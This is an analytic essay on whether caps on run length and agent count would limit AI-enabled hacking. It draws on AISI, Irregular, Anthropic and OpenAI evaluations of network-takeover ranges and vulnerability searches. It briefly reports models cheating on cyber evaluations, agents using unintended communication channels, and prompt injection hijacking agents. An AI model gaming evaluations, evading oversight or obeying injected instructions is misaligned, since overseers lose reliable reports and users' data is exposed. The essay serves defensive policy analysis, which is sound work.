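AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a joint study with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave the agents a *compaction* tool, which let them keep track of more of their history within that limit. Irregular did something similar.

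Until then, a bigger budget had rarely changed the results. Models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches, so extra tokens mostly added cost. The newer models could use 10 to 50 times the usual budget productively. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each doubling of the budget therefore added about the same number of percentage points, whether it went from 1 million to 2 million or from 25 million to 50 million. If *k* is the gain from one doubling, then

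success at budget B = success at budget A + k × log₂(B ÷ A)

The same formula gives the effect of a cap, since each halving of the budget removes *k* points. AISI illustrates the stakes with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time at 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, which is about 4.6 doublings, so *k* is 25 ÷ 4.6, or a little over 5 points. A provider that started at 50 million tokens and kept halving the budget would get these results:

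| Token budget | Success rate (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 30% |
| 25 million | 25% |
| 12.5 million | 19% |
| 6.25 million | 14% |
| 3.1 million | 8% |
| 2 million | 5% |

A token cap has to be tight to reduce the success rate much. Halving the budget from 50 million to 25 million tokens lowers the rate by only about 5 percentage points. To bring it down from 30 to 15 per cent, the provider would have to cut the budget to about 7 million tokens.

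The real tasks suggest an even smaller gain from each doubling of the token budget. Going from 10 million to 50 million tokens is 2.3 doublings, so 8 per cent of tasks works out at about 3.5 per cent per doubling. The comparison is loose because this figure counts tasks that the models solved at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. AISI also cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. In July 2026 AISI added that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the recorded successes may reflect shortcuts.

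### What an attempt costs

Long runs are cheap enough that their price alone would not limit most criminals, so a cap could add protection. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 per run for its easier challenges and up to $20 for most of the hard ones, though a few approached $100.

An attacker has to pay for failed attempts too, so Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If three of ten $10 attempts succeed, the cost per success is about $33. On the difficult challenges, cost per success first fell as the token budget grew, because very short runs hardly ever succeeded. It then rose, because the extra tokens went to agents that had already made a fatal mistake or faced a problem they could not solve at any budget.

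A provider that sets its cap below the lowest point on that curve makes each successful attack more expensive. A cap well above that point mostly ends runs that were going to fail, which could save the attacker money. The lowest point varies with the task and the model, so a single cap for all customers would be too loose for some kinds of hacking and tighter than necessary for others.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

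The tasks in the Irregular study came from each organisation's own collection. AISI's *narrow* tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. A token budget matters more in a real attack, which joins many such steps together. AISI's main cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network with about 20 computers. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

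AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. It did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, but it got stuck on that range's ordinary office computers rather than the industrial equipment.

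A month later AISI reported much better results for a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, reports that the weaker version was internal and the stronger version was the one Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners. Epoch AI puts the stronger version about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking benchmarks, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

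The strongest evidence for a length cap comes from a follow-up in summer 2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A firm cap below that would have prevented every complete takeover in those tests, without any judgement about what the agent was doing. It would not have prevented the earlier steps, and an intruder who gets halfway through a network may already have done damage.

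The ranges were also easier than many real targets because they had no defenders watching the network and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. A well-defended network would presumably take longer to attack, so the same token cap would limit attacks on it more. This remains a guess until AISI publishes budget curves for defended ranges.

AISI has since tested later models on harder targets. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) covers a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from them.

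### Time horizons and the shrinking effect of a fixed cap

AISI tracks progress with *time horizons*. It estimates how long each task in its narrow suite would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI expects it to succeed in four out of five attempts at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The figure refers to the expert's working time, not the model's.

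The *doubling time* is the number of months in which the best models' horizon doubles. AISI estimated it at eight months in November 2025, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, counting from late 2024. AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from the software results of METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than AISI's trend predicted.

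AISI measured all of these hacking horizons with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time. In effect, it held a length cap constant while the models improved, and by May 2026 the cap hardly restricted the best of them. Six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time within the cap. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time within the cap, and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

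There are only six tasks, and AISI has timed only a few experts on them, so their real difficulty is uncertain. The trend is less fragile than this might suggest, since the doubling time from before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

In AISI's summer follow-up, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. By these estimates, a provider that capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens would have cut the horizon to about a seventh.

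That reduction would last only about 13 months. By then, new models would reach 14 hours under the same cap, since a sevenfold increase takes about 2.8 doublings at 4.7 months each. To get back to 2 hours, the provider would have to divide the budget by 20 again, to 125,000 tokens, assuming the relation still held. AISI warns that its trend is not a forecast, but results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest that the increase may take less than 13 months.

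A token cap limits newer models less, partly because they need fewer tokens for the same work. In the AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of progress: solving harder tasks, solving tasks more consistently, and solving them with fewer tokens. Most of the improvement came from the first two, but newer models also used fewer tokens on four of the six sets of tasks, and the reduction was especially large in hacking.

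The trend has continued with newer models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. At the same price per token, Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less. On a separate test of multi-stage attacks, average success rose from 27 per cent with Sol to 59 per cent with Astra.

These findings support the earlier point that autonomy limits remove more capability as models improve, but they also show that models can do more under the same limit, which is what potential victims have to worry about. Among models released in the year before AISI's follow-up, the horizon grew about 60 per cent more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a fixed cap takes away more of what the best model could do. Yet a cap that kept an agent to 16-minute tasks in 2025 let a better agent do a full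 day's expert work in 2026.

### Models beyond the provider's reach

A token cap also can't be enforced on open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Price is even less of an obstacle to long runs with open-weight models. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models on The Last Ones, so comparing prices per run overstates its advantage.

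Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that another Chinese model could finish the range. Kimi K3, which its developer Moonshot AI was about to release as an open-weight model, finished in 1 of 10 attempts within 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. By then, four closed models had finished the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

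Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has closed more of the gap. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot published the model's parameters in November, and it matches Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model finished the hardest range. Mythos 5 came out in June, so a cap on Anthropic's servers could have denied attackers that level of skill for about five months. Attackers can also avoid a content filter by switching to a comparable published model, but a cap has the further weakness that the provider's newer models can do more within it.

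### Whether longer runs help outside hacking

AISI was careful in March not to generalise from hacking, noting that METR's results suggested success might not keep rising at high token budgets for all software engineering tasks. A token cap would hinder other customers far more if longer runs help everyone than if they help only hackers.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this on five well-known benchmarks, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised each token budget from the top of testers' usual range to a much higher figure, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Because the budget increases differed so much in size, the last column gives the models' average gain per doubling of the budget.

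| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
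| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's total gain was small mostly because its token budget increased by only a small amount. Its gain per doubling of the budget was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. SWE-Bench Pro came nearer to a real plateau, which fits AISI's caution about software. The mathematics result is the least reliable of the five, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

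AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent, so a plateau at 16 million does not show that programmers could manage with 2 million. Programmers gain little from extremely long runs, but a cap tight enough to hinder hackers would still reduce performance on programming tasks.

On HealthBench, by contrast, every model plateaued within 16,000 tokens, far below any cap a provider would consider. This somewhat supports the distinction between users who lack a fact and users who lack labour, since a person who wants expert advice can get nearly all of it in a short exchange. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that the plateau may partly reflect their scaffold or the AI model that graded the answers.

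AISI attributes these differences to extra tokens helping most when an agent can check its own work. A hacking agent can see whether an exploit runs, and a programming agent can run its tests, but an agent giving medical advice has no similar check. If AISI is right, length caps should work better against hacking than against misuse in fields where feedback is slow. These fields would seem to include some biology, since a laboratory experiment may take weeks.

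AISI also finds that agents need more tokens for software and hacking tasks that would take a person longer, even counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. It fits a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, where 1.0 would mean that a task twice as long takes twice as many tokens. Its rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures rise faster than the fitted law, under which an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. They are also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's success on eight-hour tasks with 2.5 million tokens. The trend is clear enough, but the rule is too rough to set a precise cap.

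### One long run or several short ones

A user who cannot have one long run may start several short ones, which would weaken a cap if the short runs worked as well. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten that split the same total budget, and counted the ten as successful if any succeeded. At the highest budgets, ten runs did better on average on all five benchmarks. The advantage was 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools. It was only 6 points on TerminalBench and about 3 on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath.

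With a smaller total token budget, one long run did better than several short ones on the three benchmarks that involve tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs overtook one only when the total reached 23 million to 30 million tokens. Below that, each short run ended before it could get far. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when it was split.

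This is modest evidence that a cap on each run has some effect even when users can start again. McFadyen and colleagues did not include hacking in this comparison, and their short runs were independent, so none could build on another's progress. A cap on each run also does not limit how many runs can happen at once or how many accounts one person can hold.

### What a cap would cost legitimate users

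The jobs honest customers most want from agents often take longer than the attacks a cap is meant to prevent. Anthropic describes a genomics project in which Mythos 5 worked largely by itself for over a week, with only high-level guidance from people. It assembled data on millions of individual cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a machine learning model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related organisms. Anthropic reports that the trained model outperformed a recent one published in the journal *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller.

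A length cap would have ended this project early. If the project needed one billion tokens, the low end of AISI's rule of thumb for a week of human work, and used them at a steady rate, a budget of 50 million would have stopped it after about eight hours, with a twentieth of the work done. A budget of 2.5 million would have stopped it after about 25 minutes.

Programming jobs can be as long as hacking tasks. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks, and got further than earlier models could. Stripe's day-long code change with Fable 5 is a commercial example of a long programming job.

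By comparison, The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and only a cap below 30 million tokens would have stopped the models AISI tested from finishing it. No cap can stop that attack and still allow the week-long projects, because the attack is shorter. The time-outs that Shavit and colleagues proposed would do little harm to a scientist who has to return once a day, but they would also do little to hinder a patient attacker unless somebody at the provider also reviews what the agent has been doing.

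## What parallel agents added in Anthropic's search for software flaws

A cap on the length of each run does not stop a user from running many agents at once, so a provider might also cap the number of agents. How much that would achieve depends on what the extra agents contribute. In August 2026, Anthropic published some evidence on this from an experiment in which AI agents looked for security flaws together. The experiment was designed to study cooperation between agents and did not test a safeguard.

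### Two ways to search the same projects

The simplest way to search a large body of code with AI is to divide it and give each part to a separate agent. Anthropic does this when it scans open-source software for Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether agents do better when they cooperate.

The researchers started 45 agents, gave each its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could post on a shared forum, and the researchers asked them to review one another's findings. A separate agent, the arbiter, decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents searched in the usual way, independently and without a forum, each in a part of the code that the researchers had chosen.

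Both groups ran Claude Mythos Preview, with these results:

| | Coordinated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens generated | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinated agents found nearly 13 times as many flaws but generated about four times as many tokens, so they found about three times as many flaws per token.

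Much of that remaining advantage comes from the coordinated agents' wider search area. The researchers had told the independent agents to focus on each project's core directories, which hold its main code. The coordinated agents could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws they found were outside the core. Counting only the roughly 133 core flaws, they found 4.9 per million tokens, about one and a half times the independent agents' rate. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure.

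Neither figure isolates the effect of cooperation. The lower one probably understates how well the agents searched the core, because it divides the flaws found there by all 27 million tokens, including those spent elsewhere. But agents that can go anywhere can also pick the easiest code and skip the rest, while an agent with a fixed assignment has to keep searching the code it was given. A cleaner test would have given both groups the same code and the same number of tokens.

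The coordinated agents found only 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57 per cent, which suggests that many more remained. If they found the same share of all core flaws, the core contained about 230, of which they missed about 100. Both figures are probably too low, because both groups were likely to find the easy flaws. These estimates fit Anthropic's observation that the coordinated agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate.

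Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws in the same coordinated arrangement, less than a sixth of Mythos Preview's total. With independent agents, Opus 4.8 found 14, and the gap between the two models was much narrower. These totals are not adjusted for token use, and an AI arbiter judged the findings. Still, they suggest that Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 could limit this kind of search more than the 1.3-fold gap in the crash-finding test implied.

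A count of flaws is also an imperfect measure of danger, because one serious flaw in a widely used program may be enough for an attack. The 45 agents found an average of about six flaws each, so an attacker limited to one agent of average performance would still have found about six in the same time. Defenders want to find all the serious flaws, so a cap on agents could hinder defenders more than attackers in this kind of search.

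### Agent count and total computation

A cap on parallel agents could reduce the total work done, slow it down, or prevent agents from sharing what they find. Anthropic's experiment doesn't separate these effects, because both groups contained many agents and no single agent did the whole job.

To limit the total number of tokens generated, a provider has to cap both the number of agents and the length of their runs, or cap the tokens an account can use. The 45 agents generated about 600,000 tokens each, or 27 million in total. One agent could generate as many if the provider let it run 45 times as long, and a cap of a million tokens per agent would not have stopped the average agent.

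Research on groups of agents often confuses agent count with total computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that *K* agents answer a question over *T* rounds, and that in every round after the first each agent reads what all the others have just written. The tokens they use would pay for this many separate answers from one model:

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

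Here *r* is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and an *r* of 0.5, the result is 10 + 10 = 20. A fair test would therefore compare the five agents with a vote among 20 independent answers, not with one answer.

A simple vote among agents can be more accurate than a debate, and it takes less computation. In one set of results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote among the five agents' opening answers, before any debate, 74.7 per cent. The debate's gain over a single answer therefore doesn't show that discussion helped. The audit covers nine studies and includes 123 comparisons in which a group of agents beat a single answer. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several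 times.

Most of those tests involve reasoning questions rather than hacking. They still matter for a cap because they show that much of a group's apparent value can come from extra attempts, which a user under a cap can make one after another.

### What scaffold studies hold fixed

An *ablation* changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. In a scaffold ablation, researchers keep the same model and change the scaffold, the tools or the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest one, which compared a single agent with four kinds of group in 260 configurations. All had the same tools and prompts and a similar amount of computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, the best group scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent. On a planning task where each step depends on the one before,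 every kind of group scored lower than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. If that holds generally, a cap on agents will remove less capability as models improve, whereas a cap on length will remove more. The threshold is uncertain, however, because the relationship behind it failed a stricter statistical check that Kim and colleagues ran, as Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*

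Yang and Shi ran their own test on simulated customer service, with a shared limit on the tokens that the agents in each conversation could write. The group did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and subject, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the 45 per cent rule predicted a benefit, removing the limit at best brought the group level with the single agent, using 5.5 times the tokens. Their design put the group at a disadvantage because the agent that planned the work could not see the tool descriptions. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents also matched or beat groups on questions that require combining several facts, when both had equal budgets for reasoning tokens.

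Extra agents look more useful in security tests, but those tests control less tightly for the amount of computation used. For *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026), David and Gervais built 20 small programs with one flaw each and tested five arrangements of agents on them in 600 runs. A single agent found and confirmed the flaw in 50.8 per cent of runs. When three agents worked separately and only the best result counted, the figure was 64.2 per cent. The three agents' advantage was 20 percentage points when agents could not see the source code, but only 6.7 points when they could.

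David and Gervais gave every arrangement the same budget per run, but spending differed. Their figures imply that three agents cost about 9 cents per run and one agent about 3 cents, so the gain may come entirely from having three attempts. The gain is also smaller than it would be if the agents succeeded independently, because when one agent fails on a target, its copies often fail too. If each agent had an independent 50.8 per cent chance on every target, at least one of three would succeed 88 per cent of the time. Anthropic saw the same uniformity in an unrelated trial, where 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name.

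Repeated attempts by a single agent show a similar pattern. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 flaws in real web applications, with at most 150 steps per attempt. GPT-5.5 found about 18 flaws in an average attempt and 31 in three uncoordinated attempts combined, or about 1.75 times as many flaws for three times the work.

A good scaffold can greatly improve a model's results on a large, messy target. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran an authorised test on a university network of about 8,000 computers. They scored agents and ten professionals on the difficulty and severity of the flaws each found. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in the team's own scaffold, ARTEMIS, beating half of the professionals. It scored 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold.

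ARTEMIS can start subagents, but they may not explain its lead. It ran at most eight at once and fewer than three on average. It also kept notes and summarised its progress so that it could keep working, and the researchers scored its first ten hours. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. On Cybench, a set of short hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. The gain on the real network may therefore come mostly from longer runs, and preventing those would require a limit on run length rather than on the number of agents.

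Specialised scaffolds do not always help. Liu and colleagues found that PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold built for security testing, failed at some network attacks that every general-purpose agent had also failed at under the same budget. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated security testing, found that most single-agent systems did about as well as the strongest multi-agent systems on easy challenges.

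The studies hold different things equal:

| Study | Task | Held equal besides the model | Total tokens fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Six sets of agent tasks | Tools, prompts, average reasoning tokens | No, only reasoning tokens |
| Tran and Kiela | Questions that combine facts | Reasoning tokens | No, only reasoning tokens |
| Yang and Shi | Customer service | Limit on tokens written per conversation | No, tokens read could differ |
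| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | General knowledge and reasoning | Tokens read and written | Yes |
| David and Gervais | Flaws in small programs | Tools, prompts, stated budget | No, spending differed |
| Lin and colleagues | A live university network | Instructions, in most cases | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated company networks | Prompts, tools, number of steps | No |
| Anthropic | Flaws in open-source code | The 15 projects | No |

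Only Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, with an open-weight model, gave each method the same total number of tokens. Debate scored 1.5 points below a vote among independent answers. None of the security studies controls for total tokens, so it is still unknown how much hacking ability comes from the number of agents rather than the amount of computation. On present evidence, limiting an account's total computation looks like a surer way to reduce harmful work than limiting how many agents it can run at once.

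### How much a cap would slow the work

Capping the number of agents most clearly affects speed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, compares single agents with teams on two tasks. In one, BrowseComp, agents search the web for obscure information. The best single agent could use up to 10 million tokens, and each team member up to 1 million. A team of five finished 5.6 times as fast as that single agent, and a team of ten finished 5.9 times as fast. The team of ten also had the highest score, 93.6 per cent, 3.1 points above the best single agent.

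Going from five agents to ten therefore added almost no speed. A cap of five would have slowed this task very little, and only a much lower cap would have slowed it substantially.

In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, without seeing the source code. A team of five was 2.2 times as fast as a single agent at reaching a score of 0.6. If coordination took no time, that speedup would mean that about a third of the work has to be done in sequence, and even an unlimited number of agents could work only about three times as fast as one. Each agent could again use up to a million tokens, so the team could use five times as many as the single agent. Anthropic acknowledges that the time saved comes from working in parallel and using more tokens.

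Anthropic estimated these speeds from token counts at fixed processing rates, plus the measured running time of the tools, to exclude delays on its own servers. It also ran the tests without safety classifiers.

Whether a delay protects anyone depends on the attack. An attacker searching public code for flaws works on their own copy, where the software's owner cannot see them. A cap mainly slows this attacker down, though defenders may find and fix some of the flaws first. Delay matters more against an intruder inside a live network, who has less time.

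In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that Anthropic's result understates what groups of agents can do in real attacks. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems. Independent agents can find a flaw contained in one piece of code, since each can search its own part. In a live attack, however, parallel agents can take more actions before the defenders respond, and they can direct each other to weaknesses that only matter in combination.

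The argument is plausible, and it implies that capping the number of agents would do more to prevent intrusions than Anthropic's experiment suggests. But Anderson does not measure the effect, and parallel work could also help the defenders. Liu and colleagues found that agents on defended networks repeatedly set off decoy systems and left warnings in the logs. More agents working at once would presumably set off more alarms. Settling the question would require comparing one agent with several on the same defended network, using the same total number of tokens. Such tests are rare. Anderson notes that, apart from a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena, only the system card for Opus 5 tests what groups of agents can do.

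### When sharing findings helps

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all agents start with the same information, exchanging messages cannot add information about the right answer. Discussion may still improve an imperfect model's reasoning, but so may any other use of extra computation. Messages can add information only when agents have seen different things, as when each searches different code.

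Anthropic's coordinated agents built tools for themselves and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. But they did not depend on each other's work, so one agent missing something did not harm another's search. The modest advantage in the core code suggests that sharing added little per token. Anthropic expects this to change, with specialised, coordinated agents eventually outperforming uncoordinated ones.

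Poorly organised sharing can make agents less effective. In David and Gervais' tests, three agents that voted on the most likely flaw confirmed 45.8 per cent, and a group led by a central planner confirmed 36.7 per cent, both worse than one agent alone. The voting agents shared only their top guesses, and the planner's group tested only its first idea, so neither result rules out gains from sharing more information.

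Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web, a job whose parts depend on each other. Each group had 12 hours. The researchers tried five models and three kinds of instruction, including one that put a single agent in charge as chief executive. Every game was bad, and the instructions made little difference.

As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller share of their proposed changes became part of the game. The drop was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Capping the number of agents would have removed very little of these models' useful work.

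Newer models wasted less work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because their agents kept to their own files and hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. Adding agents can also increase token use on smaller projects. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the group grew.

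Models may also be getting better at pooling information. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

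Limiting a user to one long-running agent may therefore lose little of the benefit of sharing between agents, as long as that agent can keep track of everything relevant. The loss would be greater for a job too large for one agent's memory, and it will probably grow as models learn to cooperate. A provider could instead restrict communication between agents without limiting their number. That would be hard to enforce when customers run their own scaffolds, because agents can exchange notes through an ordinary shared file. Some agents have also found channels that nobody meant them to have, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

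### Subagents that the model starts itself

Developers no longer have to build a scaffold to run a group of agents. OpenAI's Responses API, which connects developers' software to its models, has a multi-agent mode in beta for models that include GPT-6.2 Astra. When a developer turns this mode on in a request, the model can start subagents, give them tasks, exchange messages with them, interrupt them and combine their results. Subagents can start their own subagents, and all of them use the same model and have access to the same tools. OpenAI's servers carry out these steps, while the developer's software still runs any tools the developer has defined.

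One setting limits how many subagents can be active at once, across all levels below the main agent. OpenAI recommends the default of three for most work, but customers can raise it, and there is no fixed maximum. OpenAI also sets no fixed limit on the total number of subagents a run can create or the number of levels they can form. Even at the default setting, a run could work through hundreds of subagents, three at a time. An existing setting that caps the number of tool calls is unavailable when the mode is on.

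A related service, the Agents API, lets customers set up longer sessions in which OpenAI supplies the scaffold. According to OpenAI's guide, up to six subagents can run at once by default, and customers can choose another number or leave delegation off. Subagents inherit the main agent's connections to outside services and the credentials for them. This is convenient but departs from least privilege, because a subagent that only has to summarise a document may get access to everything the main agent can use.

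The Agents API lets customers see when a subagent starts and trace which agent ran a command, but it does not provide a full transcript of the messages between agents. The Responses API encrypts those messages. OpenAI can presumably read them on its own servers, so it can monitor a group of agents better than its customers can.

OpenAI does not describe any of these concurrency settings as a safety measure. In its guides, it recommends subagents for speed, keeping each agent focused on a limited task and covering more ground, but warns that extra agents can use more tokens. It advises against subagents when each step depends on the last or when several agents would change the same files, which matches the evidence from the planning and game-building tests. A developer can also tell the model not to start subagents unless the user asks, but this instruction is not enforced.

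Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 were similarly open-ended. In one arrangement, a lead agent could create any number of subagents. A limit that customers set for themselves does almost nothing to prevent misuse, since a malicious customer will raise it. But OpenAI runs the loop in both of its services, so it could enforce a fixed maximum on all users.

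## How ChatGPT agent was restricted by limiting its tools

OpenAI has previously enforced limits on all users of one of its consumer products, ChatGPT agent. The product launched on 17 July 2025 and could research a question over many steps, operate a web browser, run code in a terminal (a command line) and read from connected services such as Google Drive. The browser and terminal ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could control what they could do. It restricted both and also added content filters for biology.

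### Four limits and the risks behind them

OpenAI aimed most of its limits at *prompt injection*, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. An agent that follows them might send private files to the attacker or do something the user never asked for. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), such an attack could do more damage than with earlier products because this agent could use more tools at once. The card matches each limit to one or more risks:

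| Limit | What it did | Risks OpenAI listed |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal restrictions | Allowed only downloads of images and certain datasets, such as official government ones | Prompt injection |
| No memory | Switched off ChatGPT's memory | Prompt injection |
| Confirmation | Had the agent ask the user before a purchase, an email or another step that affects the outside world | Prompt injection, mistakes |
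| Watch mode | Paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank or email account, if the user became inactive or left the conversation | Prompt injection, mistakes, harmful requests from the user |

Three of these limits work outside the model. Even if an attacker takes over the agent completely, the terminal allows only the permitted downloads, and there are no stored memories to steal. Confirmation is weaker because it depends on the model asking, as OpenAI trained it to do, and a hijacked model may not ask.

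OpenAI also blocked some websites associated with harmful or illicit activity and capped use. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* lists caps of 40 requests a month for Plus subscribers and 400 for Pro subscribers, as well as limits on simultaneous tasks. These measures also limit autonomy, but OpenAI said it limited simultaneous tasks to keep the product working well for everyone.

### What OpenAI measured

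OpenAI published a measured effect for only one of the four limits, the requirement that the agent ask for confirmation. The agent asked in 91 per cent of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because the test counted some correct behaviour as failure. Among the most serious actions, it asked before 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages and 100 per cent of payments and changes to document permissions. OpenAI presents this as a test of mistakes, so it doesn't show whether a hijacked agent would still ask, or whether users notice a problem when the agent asks.

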